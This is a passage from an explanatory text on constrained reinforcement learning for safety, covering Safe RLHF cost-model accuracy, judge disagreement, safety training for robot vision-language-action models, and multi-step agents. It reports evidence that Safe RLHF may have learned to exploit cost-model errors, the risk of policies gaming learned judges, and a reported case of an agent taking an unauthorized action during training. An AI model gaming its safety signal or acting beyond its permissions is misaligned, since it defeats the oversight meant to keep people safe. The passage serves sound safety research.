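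Cost models for language make many mistakes. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the first-round cost model correctly classified 95.62% of answers as safe or harmful. Accuracy fell to 84.54% in the second round, when red-team prompts entered the data. A cost model trained on all three rounds reached 85.83%, misclassifying about one answer in seven. A model with that error rate could not by itself establish the harm rate of 2.45%, which came from human labels.

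The labels are uncertain too. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they had to combine helpfulness and safety in one judgment. Poor screening is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Dai and colleagues selected their 70 crowdworkers from about 200 candidates and rejected batches of labels that agreed too rarely with the researchers' own.

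Peng and colleagues' results show that a model's safety rating can depend heavily on the judge. For the Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 90.58% of answers safe, while GPT-4 rated 51.16% safe. Part of this gap comes from the prompts, because GPT-4 judged a largely different set. However, the gap grew from 20 percentage points before training to 39 afterwards. For the SACPO model, the gap was 21 points. GPT-4 rated that model safer than the Safe RLHF model, while the cost model rated it less safe. These results suggest that Safe RLHF learned to exploit errors in the cost model, but they do not prove it because the two judges used different prompts.

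GPT-4 can also be wrong, although Dai and colleagues found that its ratings of their models were close to those of people. They reported 2.45% harmful answers, but Peng and colleagues found 49% when they tested a public Safe RLHF model, which shows how much a harm rate depends on the prompts and the judge.

Dai and colleagues collected new labels in every round, so the next cost model could learn from answers that the previous one had scored wrongly. They also recommend checks on the prompt and the answer that are separate from the trained model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using several reward models together, and notes that larger reward models and more training data also reduce overoptimization. The same should apply to cost models. But models trained on the same labels will share any mistakes in those labels, so an ensemble cannot detect a harm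 that the crowdworkers consistently overlooked.

Tightening the cost limit is a less reliable remedy. It leaves a margin for small errors, but it also pushes the language model further toward answers that the cost model rates as very safe, and some of those ratings may be wrong.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its mistakes can break objects or injure people. *SafeVLA* (2025) trains such a model as a CMDP, with a reward for completing the task and a separate limit on each type of safety cost.

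The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the steps around training. Designers define unsafe conditions, deliberately provoke unsafe behavior, turn the conditions into costs, and test the trained policy in a range of scenarios. Provoking unsafe behavior matters because a policy learns little from a cost limit about dangers it never encounters in training. Defining the conditions explicitly also means that the cost doesn't have to come from crowdworkers' opinions, though the designers can still leave out a danger.

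According to a published summary of *SafeVLA*, the method cut safety costs by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85% on tasks in which a mobile robot handles objects. About a sixth of the original cost remains, and the percentage reduction doesn't show whether the policy met its budgets or how bad its worst episodes were.

The paper reports that the learned safety behavior carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, including altered conditions and new tasks. This is more encouraging than the insulin-dosing results discussed earlier, where constrained policies that were safe for one patient failed on others. The wider range of provoked failures may partly explain the difference, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

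Critics of SafeVLA object mainly to its limit on average cost. *VLSA* (2025) points out that nothing enforces this limit while the robot is running, so safety depends on the model's uncertain outputs. It adds a constraint layer to the finished model without further training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, argues that constrained training still helps because a policy that proposes fewer unsafe actions needs fewer corrections when it runs.

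*ShieldVLA* (September 2026) uses the reachability approach from the section on state-wise rules, with a safety critic that learns from camera images. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the paper reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and a success rate 0.13 higher.

To avoid labeling every image by hand, ShieldVLA has a vision-language model grade the scenes against a written list of criteria. The method therefore takes less work to apply to new tasks, but the cost again comes from a learned model, with the same risk that the policy will exploit its errors.

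Training also has to include failures. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA in a learned simulation that predicts both task rewards and safety costs, so the robot doesn't have to try dangerous actions in the real world. The policy's safety therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### Agents that take many steps

Language models increasingly act as agents that browse websites, run programs and call other services. A chatbot's cost model can score a finished answer, but an agent may cause harm halfway through a task, and several steps that each look harmless can cause harm together.

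*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) argues that most constrained methods suit short tasks with a single cost. Its method trains web agents with a budget for requests, a cost for accumulated delays, and penalties for failure. The system can count these costs automatically, without a learned judge. But they mostly measure the agent's resource use and reliability. An agent could stay within its request budget, finish quickly, and still change a file it had no permission to touch.

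In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had taken an unauthorized action during a training run. A guarantee covering only the final policy would not have prevented this, because the agent acted before training finished.
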